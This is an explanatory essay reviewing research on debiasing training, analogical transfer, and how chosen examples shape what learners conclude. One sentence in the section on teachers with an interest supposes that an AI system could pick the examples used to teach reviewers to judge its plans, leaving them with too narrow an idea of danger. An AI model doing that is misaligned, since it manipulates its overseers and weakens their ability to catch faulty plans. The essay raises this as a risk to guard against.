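Korteling and colleagues searched for every study that tested whether the effects of training against biases last or transfer. Studies of lasting effects had to test people at least two weeks after training. Studies of transfer had to use a disguised measure of real behaviour, in a different setting and on a different type of problem from the training. Of the 52 articles they found, 12 qualified. All 12 measured whether the effects lasted, but only the racing-team study also measured transfer.

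The 12 articles on duration also cover a narrow range of training. Eleven tested games or videos, mostly from the same US intelligence programme and on the same six biases. No follow-up went beyond 12 weeks. The games generally still showed a benefit at the last test and usually beat the videos, but in the evaluation with the untrained group, the three best games were no better than a video on the same biases after 12 weeks.

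The twelfth study, by Aczel and colleagues, compared two ways of teaching 154 people about biases. One group learned definitions and strategies, while the other practised seeing the analogy between situations that tend to produce the same bias. Four weeks later, the analogy training had helped with a group of statistical errors, such as ignoring sample size, but not with the other biases. Asked whether they remembered making a decision differently because of the training on statistical errors, 58% of the analogy group said yes, as did 32% of the others. Korteling and colleagues reasonably don't count this as evidence of transfer, since people may remember using a course because they enjoyed it.

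They searched for the words "debiasing" and "bias mitigation", so they missed or excluded work under other names. The Michigan telephone survey on baseball disguised its purpose as carefully as the racing case did, but it is not among the 12. The count therefore understates what psychologists know about teaching people to judge better, though it is probably about right for short courses on named biases.

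Korteling and colleagues believe that many biases come from the way the brain is built, and they expect more from changing the conditions in which people decide than from training. Their examples include checklists and the "premortem", in which a team imagines that its project has failed and asks why. With either method, people don't have to notice for themselves that a bias might be at work, which is the step that training most often fails to ensure.

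### Fifty-four trials with students

There is more evidence on the easier question of whether training reduces bias at all. Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases*, found 54 randomised trials with 10,941 participants. On average, training reduced how often people committed biases by 0.26 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.14 to 0.39), so the average trained student would do better than about 60% of untrained students. The 0.26 estimate uses 160 of the review's 383 results and draws on 41 of the trials.

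The average of 0.26 doesn't show how much of the benefit would survive a change of subject or format, because new questions of a practised type count towards it in the same way as less familiar ones would. The reviewers conclude that teaching can reduce bias "on targeted tasks", and they leave open whether the improvement carries over to decisions outside the classroom. Even for targeted tasks, the average may be too high, because every trial had an unclear or high risk of bias in its methods and there were some signs that unsuccessful trials had gone unpublished.

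In *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, an informal account of the review, two of the reviewers write that games did better than lectures and that overconfidence responded well to training with good feedback, but that confirmation bias "proved almost impossible to budge". That fits poorly with both the detective game and the racing case, where confirmation bias was the main target.

The results conflict partly because the figures come from different comparisons. The game's effect of 0.58 after eight weeks is a before-and-after figure. In the randomised comparison with the video, the effect is about a third of a standard deviation, close to the average in the review. The game may also be unusually good, since it combines practice with personal feedback, while many of the trials tested plainer lessons. The Paris result alone suggests that training against confirmation bias works, but the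 wider record gives less reason for confidence.

### Professional risk analysts

Nearly all these studies used students. Reviewers of important plans would more likely be experienced professionals, who might have less to learn or be less willing to learn it. Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, trained people who had helped write one European country's official assessment of threats such as floods, terrorism and nuclear accidents. Seventy-one analysts took part at a conference, and 56 completed enough of both tests. The researchers estimated that these 56 were more than half of all such analysts in the country. They also trained 118 master's students in related subjects, and 116 completed both tests.

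The session took about 40 minutes. Participants heard a 15-minute lecture on biases and then worked through the racing-team case as a group. Before and after the session, they answered card puzzles and problems like the one about the cake, some with everyday content and others about national risks.

Confirmation bias fell by similar amounts in risk analysts and students, and as much on everyday problems as on national risks. The analysts also started out less biased than the students, even outside their own field. The researchers had expected an advantage only within it, because other studies suggest that expertise seldom helps elsewhere. The difference remained after adjusting for age, education and work experience, but the groups differ in many other ways, and people who become risk analysts may already have reasoned more carefully before entering the field.

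The study is weaker evidence of transfer than the Paris one. It had no untrained group, and everyone had worked through a long set of similar puzzles less than two hours earlier, so practice could explain some or all of the improvement. The second test came immediately after the session and used the same two types of problem. The racing case, which was the distant test in Paris, was part of the lesson here. After training, the analysts still gave the biased answer to more than a third of the questions, and the students to more than two fifths.

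Both groups still thought they were less biased than the average person, and their opinion of themselves had almost no relation to how well they did on the problems. The people whose opinion of themselves changed most were not the ones who improved most. Asking trained reviewers whether they had benefited therefore would not show who had. A team would have to test them on new cases with known answers.

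### Judging treatment claims in Uganda

The largest trials of this kind of teaching took place in East African schools and concerned health claims. The Informed Health Choices project listed concepts people need to judge whether a treatment works, such as that one person's experience is a poor guide to a treatment's effects, and that a new or expensive treatment isn't necessarily better than the alternatives. These concepts resemble the rules in a critical-thinking course, but each is tied to a particular kind of weak claim.

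In the main trial, published in *The Lancet* in 2017, Nsangi, Semakula and colleagues randomly assigned 120 primary schools in central Uganda to use the project's materials or carry on as usual. Teachers using the materials attended a two-day workshop, then taught nine 80-minute lessons over one term from an illustrated textbook, to children mostly aged about 10 to 12. The lessons covered 12 concepts. At the end of term, more than 10,000 children took a test with two multiple-choice questions on each concept. The questions were about claims and comparisons the children had not met in class.

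| | Schools with the lessons | Other schools |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, end of term | 62% | 43% |
| Passed (at least 13 of 24 right), end of term | 69% | 27% |
| Average score, one year later | 69% | 53% |
| Passed, one year later | 80% | 52% |

At the end of term, the trained children scored about 1.1 standard deviations higher on average than children in the other schools, a gap roughly four times the average in Swaryandini and colleagues' review. They had 12 hours of teaching, much more than most debiasing programmes offer, and whole schools were assigned at random, so keener pupils are unlikely to explain the gap. But the test favoured the trained children. The project's researchers had developed it around the concepts in the lessons, and the other schools taught no comparable material. Each question was short and contained all the information needed to answer it.

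The follow-up is unusual because it lasted a year and still found a large benefit. The gap in pass rates narrowed from 42 percentage points to 29, mostly because more children in the other schools passed. They were older and had taken the test before, and either could have helped.

The team also made a podcast for parents and tested it with 675 of them. Soon after listening, 71% passed a similar test, compared with 38% of a control group that heard ordinary health announcements. A year later the pass rates were about 47% and 40%, so most of the advantage had gone. Parents and children differ in too many ways to compare the results directly, but the contrast suggests that a term of lessons with exercises has a more lasting effect than a series of recordings.

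Later trials with more than 11,000 students in 244 secondary schools in Kenya, Rwanda and Uganda again found large gains at the end of the course, so the approach is not limited to one set of schools or one age group.

Much less is known about daily life, because the main results come from written tests and the evidence on what children and parents do with a claim at home rests largely on their own reports. On a test, a child is told that there is a claim to judge and can choose the right answer from a list. When a neighbour recommends a herbal remedy, the child has to notice that this is a claim, remember the lesson and think of the missing comparison, perhaps while a trusted adult is waiting for them to take the medicine.

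## Recognising, recalling and applying a learned concept in a new case

Barnett and Ceci divided transfer into three steps: recognising that something learned is relevant, recalling it and applying it. A child faced with a neighbour's herbal remedy has to take all three.

*Transfer* explains that recognising, recalling and applying a concept depend on different things. Recognition depends partly on wording, so biology students may not connect "energy" with something their chemistry teacher called "heat" or "potential". Recall depends on how recently people learned the concept and how much they have practised retrieving it. Application depends on how they have organised their knowledge. For example, some students think of energy as central to chemistry but not to biology, and tend to discount it in biology classes.

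A person has to get through all three steps, so the probabilities multiply:

P(transfer) = P(recognise) × P(recall given recognition) × P(apply given recall)

Suppose 70% of people notice that a concept is relevant, 80% of those remember it, and 75% of those who remember it apply it correctly. Only 42% of people (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75) then complete all three steps, even though each step looks fairly reliable. The weakest step also limits what can be gained from improving the others. If only 20% of people notice that the concept is relevant, at most 20% will transfer it, even with perfect recall and application.

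The formula is a simplification. It leaves out people who find the right answer without the concept, and its first two steps overlap, because people often recognise that an old case is relevant only after recalling it. Application also has parts, and Novick and Holyoak (1991) distinguish mapping (working out what in the old case corresponds to what in the new one) from adaptation (adjusting the old solution to fit).

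### The fortress and the tumour

The best-known evidence on recognition comes from a puzzle about a patient with a stomach tumour that doctors can't operate on. Strong rays would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue in their path, while weak rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) first gave people a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, but they are mined so that only small groups can pass safely. The general sends the army in small groups down different roads so that they arrive at the same time. The table combines results from three of the paper's experiments and counts both partial and complete solutions.

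| What people had read | Help | People | Solved the tumour problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| No story | None | 50 | 8% |
| Fortress story, still in front of them | Hint | 47 | 76% |
| Fortress story and two others, from memory | None | 15 | 20% |
| Fortress story and two others, from memory | Hint | 12 | 92% |
| Fortress story alone, from memory | None at first | 37 | 43% |
| The same people, on a further attempt | Hint | 37 | 76% |

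People given the hint were told only that an earlier story might help, not how. In the experiment with three stories, people with and without the hint had remembered the fortress story equally well, recalling about three quarters of its details, so forgetting can't explain the gap between 20% and 92%. Of the 15 people without the hint, 12 said it had not occurred to them to use the stories.

Those groups were small, but the pattern has held up. Pedone, Hummel and Holyoak (2001) report that in the experiments Gick and Holyoak published in 1980 and 1983, about 10% of people solved the problem with no story, 30% with a story, and 80% with a story and a hint. Bauernschmidt, in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, also found that the hint helped, and compares noticing an analogy to remembering to do something you had planned. People can forget a plan at the moment they need it,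 as when someone who knows they have a letter to post walks past the postbox.

We can roughly estimate P(recognise) from these figures. About 10% of people would have solved the problem without the story. Among the other 90%, the story alone helped (30 − 10) / 90, or 22%, and the story with a hint helped (80 − 10) / 90, or 78%. If everyone given the hint made the connection, then P(recognise) without it was 22 / 78, or about 0.3, even though people had read the story shortly before.

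This estimate covers more than recognition in the strict sense, because a hint also prompts people to search their memory. The extra time from a further attempt probably matters little. In a control group of ten people who read an irrelevant story, one had already solved the problem and nobody else solved it later.

Whether an idea comes to mind also depends on how people first understood it. Pedone and colleagues showed students diagrams of arrows converging on a point. Still diagrams did not help until the students got a hint. When the arrows moved, 55% solved the tumour problem without a hint, compared with 11% of students who saw no diagram. Moving arrows that pointed outwards gave no such benefit. The researchers suggest that students saw the moving arrows as forces heading for a target, which is how the tumour problem describes the rays, but saw the still arrows as just lines. Each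 group had only about 20 students, but the result suggests that better teaching can improve recognition without any reminder. Gick and Holyoak (1983) found in *Schema induction and analogical transfer* that comparing two stories instead of reading one also helps.

### From noticing a case to using it

To apply the fortress story, a person has to match the fortress with the tumour, the army with the rays, and small groups of soldiers with weak rays. According to Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, once people have matched two cases like this, they carry over whatever the new case lacks as a possible inference. Here they would carry over the idea of many routes, because the tumour problem never mentions more than one. The match is imperfect because the mines would blow up the army, whereas the rays do the damage themselves.

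Gick and Holyoak tested how much the match matters by giving another group a story about a parade. The general again splits up the army and sends it down different roads, but this time to impress a dictator with a display visible to the whole country. These people had the story in front of them and the same hint, so they had little to recognise or recall. Only 49% of them solved the tumour problem, compared with 76% of those with the fortress story. People found the general's method harder to use when it had served a different purpose.

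### How novices and experts sort physics problems

Physicists get no hint about which law applies to a new problem, so they have to recognise it themselves. In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) asked eight doctoral students in physics and eight undergraduates who had just finished a term of mechanics to sort 24 textbook problems by how they would solve them. The students had no pencil or paper, so they couldn't work out the answers first.

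The undergraduates and the doctoral students both sorted the physics problems into between eight and nine piles on average, but they used different criteria. The undergraduates grouped problems that involved the same objects, such as blocks on slopes or rotating discs, while the doctoral students grouped problems that could be solved with the same law, such as the conservation of energy. The doctoral students also took longer, at about 45 seconds per problem compared with 30 for the undergraduates.

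For a second study, the researchers wrote 20 problems in which the objects and the laws varied separately. Two of the problems were identical except for the question at the end, but required different laws. One undergraduate, who sorted entirely by surface features, labelled a pile "conservation of energy" because the problems mentioned energy, although their solutions depended on the conservation of momentum. People can evidently know the name of a concept and still misjudge which problems it applies to, because the name can act as a surface feature.

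A physics professor who had already thought about how to solve the problems sorted all but one by the expected law. A fourth-year physics student also sorted by law, but split the force problems according to the objects in them.

The study had too few people to show how sharply experts and novices differ. In *Assessing expertise in introductory physics using categorization task*, Mason and Singh gave a similar task to three introductory classes of more than a hundred students each. They found a large overlap between introductory students and graduate students, so some people learn to recognise principles long before they are experts.

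### Two experiments in which hints did not help

If recognition were always the main obstacle, a reminder should always help. Van Peppen, van Gog and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Identifying obstacles to transfer of critical thinking skills* with 196 psychology students in a laboratory and 104 biology and chemistry students in a classroom. After exclusions, they analysed results from 188 students in the laboratory and 97 in the classroom.

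The students watched a 15-minute video about critical thinking and the logic of "if" statements, then practised on four problems and saw a worked solution to each. They learned to judge arguments such as "If a disease is caused by parasites, then it is infectious. Malaria is infectious. Therefore malaria is caused by parasites." The conclusion is true but does not follow, because an infectious disease could have another cause.

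The test had three kinds of question. Some had the same format as the practice problems but new topics. The near-transfer questions put similar arguments into short news articles. The far-transfer questions were versions of Wason's card puzzle, such as choosing which of four bacterial strains to test in order to check a rule about antibiotic resistance. The table gives average scores as a percentage of the maximum.

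| Questions | Laboratory, before and after | Classroom, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Same format, new topic | 42%, 65% | 38%, 65% |
| News articles (near transfer) | 25%, 61% | 22%, 52% |
| Card puzzles (far transfer) | 17%, 35% | 17%, 36% |

Students improved on all three, though without an untrained group nobody can say how much of this came from taking the test twice. The researchers were more interested in what would help with the transfer questions. They randomly assigned students to one of four conditions:

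- no help
- a reminder that they could use the rules from the lesson
- the reminder, plus an instruction to write down the rules they remembered
- the reminder, plus a printed sheet of the rules

The four groups did not differ significantly on either kind of transfer question in either experiment. Even students who had the rules beside them did not clearly do better than those with no help. Van Peppen and colleagues concluded that students mainly had trouble applying what they knew.

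Application might be so hard in the card puzzles partly because each strain of bacteria requires a different one of the lesson's four rules. A student who applied each rule correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors, would get all four right in only 41% of puzzles (0.8⁴). The student also has to use the rules in an unfamiliar way, to work out which facts could prove a rule false rather than whether a conclusion follows from given facts, as in the lesson.

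Recall may have been an obstacle too. Most students who tried to write down the rules left some out. In the laboratory, those who remembered more did better on the near-transfer questions (a correlation of 0.41) and the far-transfer questions (0.34). The experiments could easily have missed a small benefit from the reminders or the sheet. The researchers calculated that they had a 47% chance of detecting a small effect in the laboratory and a 25% chance in the classroom.

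### Why both results can be right

Gick and Holyoak presented the fortress story as part of a memory test, so people had no reason to connect it with a medical puzzle. Van Peppen and colleagues tested students' reasoning immediately after teaching them to reason, so the students hardly needed to be told that the lesson was relevant. But the rules of logic are not as easy to use, once they come to mind, as the general's plan in the fortress story.

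Invented but plausible numbers show how much this matters.

| | Recognise | Recall | Apply | Success without a hint | Success with a hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fortress story | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 24% | 81% |
| Logic lesson | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 27% | 28% |

The success rates without a hint are almost the same, but a hint more than triples one and barely changes the other. With these numbers, a sheet of rules that made recall perfect would raise success after the logic lesson from 27% to 40%. That gain would be about 0.4 standard deviations on the far-transfer questions, and an experiment with fewer than 50 students per group would fail to detect it about half the time. So the null result is strong evidence that recognition and recall were not the only obstacles, but weak evidence that recall didn't matter.

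A low score on an unfamiliar case is therefore weak evidence of what went wrong. Someone reviewing plans would probably be between these two situations, knowing that some of their training might be relevant but not which part. Recognition may also get worse with time, as it seemed to in Fong and Nisbett's experiment on statistical reasoning.

### Analogies outside the laboratory

The psychologist Kevin Dunbar objected that laboratory experiments underestimate people's ability to use analogies. He sat in on molecular biology lab meetings and heard scientists use analogies regularly, often ones based on structure. Isabelle Blanchette and Dunbar also found that newspaper articles about a referendum in Quebec compared it to things as remote from politics as sport and family life. When they asked people to produce their own analogies for a political problem, most of those were also based on structure.

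One explanation is that people in everyday life can draw on anything they know well. In the fortress experiments, participants needed one particular story that someone else had chosen and they had read only once. The experiments may therefore underestimate how readily people use knowledge they have had for years.

But observers in natural settings can count only the analogies people make, so they can't tell how many useful ones people miss. The biologists also drew most of their comparisons from other work in biology. In one psychology laboratory, researchers never reasoned from a very different field when they discussed their work among themselves, although speakers in formal talks often did. Speakers have time to look for a comparison that explains something they already understand. The lack of distant comparisons in informal discussion fits the experiments, since Catrambone and Holyoak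 (1989) report that people connect two cases unprompted much less often when the cases come from different fields and look dissimilar.

Dunbar's evidence is good evidence that people can see more than surface features. It is weaker evidence that someone will notice when one specific concept from a recent course applies, which a reviewer would need to do.

### Transfer as faster learning

*Rethinking Transfer* (Bransford and Schwartz, 1999) raised a different objection. Researchers usually test transfer by giving people a new problem and no help. Outside such tests, people can ask questions, look things up and revise their first attempt. What they learned earlier may then help them learn faster rather than solve the problem immediately, which Bransford and Schwartz call preparation for future learning.

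In one example, children of about 10 and college students drew up plans to protect bald eagles. Both groups produced poor plans, as if the college students' extra years of school had made no difference. But when they had the chance to ask questions, the children asked about individual birds, such as what they eat, while the college students asked what kind of ecosystem eagles need. The college students were in a much better position to learn how to write a good plan.

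The National Research Council describes an experiment that measured such a benefit. One group of college students read and summarised a text about memory and then heard a lecture. A second group compared simplified data from memory experiments and then heard the same lecture. A third spent twice as long on the data but had no lecture. The second group did much better than the other two at predicting the results of a new experiment. If the researchers had tested only students who had not heard the lecture, they would have concluded that working with the data was of little use.

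This is a serious objection to treating every failed transfer test as proof that people learned nothing useful. Sometimes a fairer test would be to teach trained and untrained people to judge a new kind of case and compare how long each group takes to learn, using the savings formula from the lever game. However, faster learning helps only if people have time to learn, have a reliable source of answers or feedback, and realise that there is something to find out. Someone who sees nothing odd in a plan will approve it without asking questions, however quickly they could have learned the answers.

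### What hints and checklists can repair

A hint can help someone who has not recognised that a learned concept applies to a new case, but somebody has to know when to give it. A colleague who says "this looks like regression to the mean" has already recognised the concept for them. A vaguer hint is enough when there are few possibilities. In Gick and Holyoak's experiment with three stories, 11 of the 12 people given a hint found the solution, although the hint did not say which story to use. A hint to think back over a course with a hundred concepts would probably help much less.

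A checklist avoids this problem because the reviewer considers every concept every time. It can also make up for failures of recall if it includes each rule in full. But the reviewer has to answer many irrelevant questions, and may get some of them wrong. Suppose a checklist has 20 questions, and each leads the reviewer to object mistakenly to 5% of sound plans. If the errors are independent, 64% of sound plans (1 − 0.95²⁰) will face at least one mistaken objection.

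Reminders can also narrow people's thinking. Gick and Holyoak found that people given no story proposed an average of 2.1 solutions besides the intended one, compared with 1.2 for people given the fortress story and a hint. Only 2% of those given the fortress story suggested protecting the healthy tissue, compared with 28% of those given no story. This does little harm when the story points to the right answer, but an analogy can mislead.

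In another of their experiments, people first had to think of their own way to capture the fortress. Some suggested sending small groups down one road, one after another. Of these, 42% later suggested spreading the rays out over time, compared with 14% of the others. That would not work, because weak rays don't harm the tumour.

Hints and checklists do little to help people apply a concept. A checklist can remind a reviewer to look for a fair comparison group, but the reviewer still has to judge whether a comparison is fair. *Easier Said Than Taught* (2026), a review of critical-thinking courses in higher education, concludes that far transfer requires practice at using knowledge in unfamiliar contexts. Van Peppen and colleagues similarly recommend that students repeatedly recall rules and apply them to different examples, with explanations of their mistakes. But they report that short courses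 in which students did varied practice, repeatedly recalled material or explained their own reasoning had not produced transfer to new types of reasoning problem. They suspect that such courses may need to be longer.

People who train reviewers could use the same experimental design to find out which step is failing. They would give trained reviewers new cases with known answers and randomly assign each reviewer to get no help, a reminder or a full list of the concepts. If the reminder raises scores, reviewers were failing to recognise when to use their training. If only the list raises scores, they had forgotten some of the concepts. If neither does, and the groups are large enough to detect a modest effect, more reminders are unlikely to help much, and the course needs to spend more time on applying each concept.

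## What a chosen set of examples teaches

People usually learn a new concept from a few examples that someone else picked, and a few examples always fit more than one concept. Three failed building projects might equally illustrate "nobody checked the design independently" or "the same contractor did the work". The concept learners infer determines which new cases they can judge.

### Why a narrow set teaches a narrow concept

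Suppose a computer has a rule for the whole numbers from 1 to 100 and gives 25, 75 and 100 as examples that fit. The rule could be "multiples of 25", which has four members, or "multiples of 5", which has 20. Both fit all three examples, but "multiples of 25" is much more likely, because three randomly chosen multiples of 5 would rarely all be multiples of 25.

Bayesian models of learning, which treat beliefs as probabilities, put a number on this. If each example is a random member of the concept, then

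probability of *n* examples = (1 / size of the concept)ⁿ

The three examples have a probability of (1/4)³, or 1 in 64, under the narrow rule and (1/20)³, or 1 in 8,000, under the broad one. They are therefore 5³, or 125, times as likely under the narrow rule. Psychologists call this the size principle. Prior beliefs also matter, but someone who at first thought "multiples of 5" ten times as likely should still end up favouring "multiples of 25" by 12.5 to 1.

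A learner who starts out thinking the two rules are equally likely should give 35 a 1 in 6 chance of fitting the correct rule after seeing one multiple of 25, 1 in 26 after two, and 1 in 126 after three. More examples of the same kind make the learner more confident that other kinds don't belong.

The more varied the examples are, the further beyond them a learner can reasonably generalize. A doctor might assume that healthy levels of some hormone form an unbroken range, and measure three healthy patients. If their levels are 30, 50 and 60, the narrowest possible range is 30 points wide. The measurements are (30/40)³, or 42%, as probable under a range that extends 10 points higher as under the narrowest one, so 70 could easily be healthy. If the levels are 58, 59 and 60, the same extension makes them only (2/12)³, or 0.5%, as probable.

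These calculations depend on where the examples came from. If someone had picked 25, 75 and 100 without knowing the rule and the computer had confirmed that they fit, the examples would not favour either rule, because both rules would have given the same answers.

People often generalise roughly as the size principle predicts. *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* (Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, 2014) describes experiments in which Xu and Tenenbaum taught children and adults a new word. The learners applied the word more broadly after one example than after three. But in many models of categorisation, each remembered example makes people more likely to include similar things, so extra examples shouldn't make them generalise more narrowly. Hendrickson, Perfors and colleagues (2019), in *Sample size, number of categories and sampling assumptions*, point out that the leading models of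 categorisation and generalisation make qualitatively different predictions. The size principle is a sound account of what random examples justify, but people may not always follow it.

### What a helpful teacher adds

Teachers don't pick examples at random. Anyone who wanted to teach "multiples of 5" would avoid starting with 25, and learners can take that into account. Shafto and colleagues describe the two sides with a pair of formulas, in which ∝ means "is proportional to":

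teacher's chance of choosing an example ∝ (learner's resulting belief in the right concept)^α

learner's belief in a concept ∝ prior belief × teacher's chance of choosing that example

The number α measures how hard the teacher tries to help. When α is 0, the teacher picks examples at random. The researchers set it to 1. Because each formula depends on the other, the model alternates between them until the results stop changing.

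Suppose the learner has seen only the number 25. If it were a random example, it would favour "multiples of 25" over "multiples of 5" by 5 to 1. But a helpful teacher of "multiples of 5" has 16 better choices, such as 35, that would rule out "multiples of 25". The first formula implies that this teacher would choose 25 only 1% of the time, whereas a teacher of "multiples of 25" would choose it 25% of the time. A learner who realises this should favour "multiples of 25" by 25 to 1. Another round of the same reasoning raises the odds to 105 to 1, so a single example from a trusted teacher can be almost as informative as three random ones.

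Shafto and colleagues tested the model with a game about a hidden rectangle on a board. A learner who doesn't rely on a teacher needs six particular points, two inside the rectangle and four just outside its edges, to be certain where it is. A learner who trusts the teacher can make a strong guess from two points in opposite corners. Students who played the teacher favoured the corners. After adjusting for area, 87% of the points they chose inside the rectangle were in a corner, and 97% of those they chose outside it were in the band nearest its edge. Learners who believed that a teacher had chosen two inside points drew rectangles with those points near the corners, while learners who had picked the points themselves did not.

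In another experiment, 84 people saw three "widgets", which were lines of various lengths, and then rated whether lines of other lengths were widgets too. Some saw lines that an earlier participant had selected for teaching, often one short, one medium and one long. Others saw randomly chosen widgets. In both groups, the researchers told some people that a teacher had chosen the lines and others that the lines were random. People who believed a teacher had chosen the lines accepted a narrower range of lengths. The test statistics imply a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations.

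### Mistaken teachers and teachers with an interest

People who saw random lines but believed that a teacher had chosen them accepted the narrowest range of widgets. A good teacher would have shown how far the category extends, so they had reason to think that the lines marked its limits. Every example they saw was correct, but trusting that a teacher had chosen the lines made them too sure about where the category ended.

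A mistaken teacher can cause the same problem. If the rule is "multiples of 5" but the teacher thinks it is "multiples of 25", every example will be correct, but learners will still become almost certain that 35 doesn't belong.

Someone with an interest in the result could do this deliberately. A manufacturer that trains safety inspectors could show them only designs with the same conspicuous fault. All the designs would really be dangerous, but the inspectors would learn too narrow an idea of danger and might approve designs with other faults. An AI system could do the same if it chose the examples used to teach people to judge its plans.

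Even mild suspicion should weaken a learner's conclusions a lot. Suppose the learner thinks there is a 10% chance that the teacher would show only multiples of 25 whichever rule was true. After three examples, the odds in favour of the narrow rule are no longer 125 to 1 but

1 / (0.9/125 + 0.1) = 9.3 to 1

More examples from this teacher can't raise the odds above 10 to 1, because a biased teacher would have shown the same ones. But the learner can settle the matter by asking someone reliable whether 35 fits. So learners can learn more from choosing a few cases themselves, with answers from a source that has no stake in the outcome, than from seeing many more of the teacher's examples.

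Teaching can also discourage such questions. Shafto and colleagues cite an experiment by Bonawitz and colleagues in which preschool children explored less after a knowledgeable teacher demonstrated something, but not after someone without that knowledge showed them the same thing. The children seem to have assumed that a knowledgeable teacher would have shown them anything else worth finding.

### Comparing cases and mixing categories

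The size principle describes what learners could conclude from a set of examples, but learners may not reach that conclusion. The same two cases can produce different results depending on whether people study them separately or side by side. Gentner, Loewenstein and Thompson (2003), in *Learning and Transfer: A General Role for Analogical Encoding*, taught novices negotiation strategies through written cases. People who compared two cases did markedly better than people who studied them separately. In a further experiment, people who had more help with the comparison were more likely to use what they had learned when they negotiated face to face.

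Comparison probably helps because it shows which details don't matter. If one case is about selling a farm and the other is about hiring an actor, the lesson can't be about land or films. Someone who studies the cases separately may remember one as a story about farming and the other as a story about films, and never notice that they share a strategy. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) call comparison the best-established way to help people transfer this kind of structure, and find the evidence for other kinds of intensive study, such as explaining examples to oneself, less consistent. They helped develop the method, but Gick and Holyoak had already found a similar benefit with stories like the fortress story.

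People can also benefit from seeing different categories next to each other. Kornell and Bjork (2008) taught people to recognise painters' styles, either by showing all of one painter's works together or by mixing the painters. Mixing made people better at identifying new paintings by the same artists, although most of them thought grouping had worked at least as well. Mixing probably helps because seeing different painters' works side by side makes it easier to notice what distinguishes them. The test measured near transfer, since the artists were already familiar.

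A nearby negative closely resembles a positive example but lacks the property that matters, which makes this kind of contrast as sharp as possible. In the rectangle game, the most informative points outside the rectangle were those just beyond its edge. However, nearby negatives help only if learners can see the difference. When Avrahami and colleagues asked people to teach categories of shapes that were hard to tell apart, the teachers tended to choose clear examples far from the boundary. A course might therefore do best to start with clear cases and add nearby negatives later.

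### An experiment in which contrasting examples did not help

By the same reasoning, putting a correct solution next to an incorrect one should help people see what makes the correct one right. Studies in mathematics, including Durkin and Rittle-Johnson (2012), have found that it does. Van Peppen, Verkoeijen and colleagues tested the idea on 170 first-year students at a Dutch university of applied sciences in *Enhancing students' critical thinking skills* (2021), a separate study from their experiments with hints.

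The students all watched a 12-minute video about two kinds of problem. One kind asked them to judge whether a conclusion followed from its premises, even if the conclusion was obviously untrue. The other was about the rule that two things together can't be more likely than one of them alone. The students were then randomly assigned to four groups, which practised on four problems in different ways. One group compared a correct solution with an incorrect one, one studied only correct solutions, one studied only incorrect solutions, and one solved the problems themselves.

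The final test also included two kinds of problem the lesson had not covered: Wason's card puzzle and questions in which people tend to ignore how common something is. The table gives average scores.

| Type of practice | Taught problems, before | Taught problems, straight after | Untaught problems, straight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and incorrect solutions compared | 26% | 48% | 16% |
| Correct solutions only | 26% | 51% | 21% |
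| Incorrect solutions only | 28% | 47% | 18% |
| Solving problems | 29% | 57% | 18% |

Students improved a lot on the taught problems, and scores were slightly higher still three weeks later. But the four groups did not differ significantly on either kind of problem. (The published scores on untaught problems seem too low. They match the study's item-by-item results only if the researchers divided by six questions, although they had dropped two. With four questions, the averages would range from about 24% to 31%. This doesn't affect the comparison between groups.)

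The result is better evidence about the taught problems than about transfer. The pretest had no untaught problems, so nobody can tell whether students improved on them. The four transfer questions also measured ability poorly, with a reliability of only 0.31, where 1 means a perfectly consistent test. At that reliability, a real advantage of 0.5 standard deviations would look like about 0.28 (0.5 × √0.31). A comparison of two groups of about 40 students would detect an advantage of that size only about a quarter of the time.

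The researchers suggest several reasons why comparing solutions gave no advantage. Everyone had already seen two worked examples in the video, and four practice problems may have been too few. Students in the other groups had to explain answers, which may have helped them just as much. The students who compared solutions may also have skimmed, since they spent about eight and a half minutes on practice, while those who studied only correct or only incorrect solutions spent about 14. Those who reported more effort during the comparisons tended to improve less. In some of the successful mathematics studies, the materials clearly marked the wrong solutions and prompted pupils to reflect on them, whereas the Dutch students had to work out which solution was wrong.

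The conflict with the negotiation study is probably smaller than it looks, because participants in the two studies compared different things. The negotiators compared different stories that shared a strategy, so they could separate the strategy from the stories. The Dutch students compared two solutions to one problem, which can show where a mistake lies but not which details of the problem are irrelevant. The negotiators also had to use a strategy they had studied, while the untaught problems required rules that the lesson had not taught in that form. Van Peppen and colleagues hoped that students would adapt what they knew about logic and probability, but understanding one rule better may not help much with another.

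### Predictions outside the trained range

Some concepts are relationships between quantities, such as how a drug's effect changes with the dose. With these concepts, researchers can measure exactly how judgment changes as cases move away from the examples. In *Extrapolation* (DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel, 1997), 108 students learned to predict how strongly an unnamed substance would arouse people. The amount of the substance could range from 0 to 100, and the arousal level from 0 to 250. During 200 practice trials, students saw only amounts between 30 and 70 and were told the right answer after each prediction. They then made 45 predictions without feedback, a third of them within the trained range and the rest above or below it.

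By the end of training, students' predictions were off by an average of only 2.4 points. On new amounts within the trained range, the average error was 3.2. Outside that range, their predictions usually moved in the right direction but drifted away from the right answers. One group had learned a curve that peaks in the middle:

arousal = 210 − (amount − 50)² / 12

The right answer is about 10 at both extreme amounts, 1 and 99. Even after the researchers excluded the seven students in this group who had not extended the pattern at both ends, the average predictions were about 63 and 81.

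DeLosh and colleagues explain these errors with a model in which people remember individual examples and extend the trend between neighbouring ones in a straight line. At an amount of 70, the curve has fallen to about 177 and is dropping by 3.3 points for each extra unit. If it kept dropping at that rate, it would reach 80 at an amount of 99, almost exactly what the students predicted. The match is worse at the low end, where a straight line also gives 80. Students who had learned a straight-line relationship also erred, predicting values that were too low, so the model needs further assumptions to fit everyone's predictions.

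Some students practised on 8 different amounts and others on 20 or 50, all from the same range. The number of amounts made no reliable difference to how they did inside or outside that range.

Testing only amounts between 30 and 70 would also have hidden large differences between students. All 36 who learned the peaked curve would have looked competent, but outside that range 29 continued the curve in both directions, five continued it only downwards, and two repeated answers from training.

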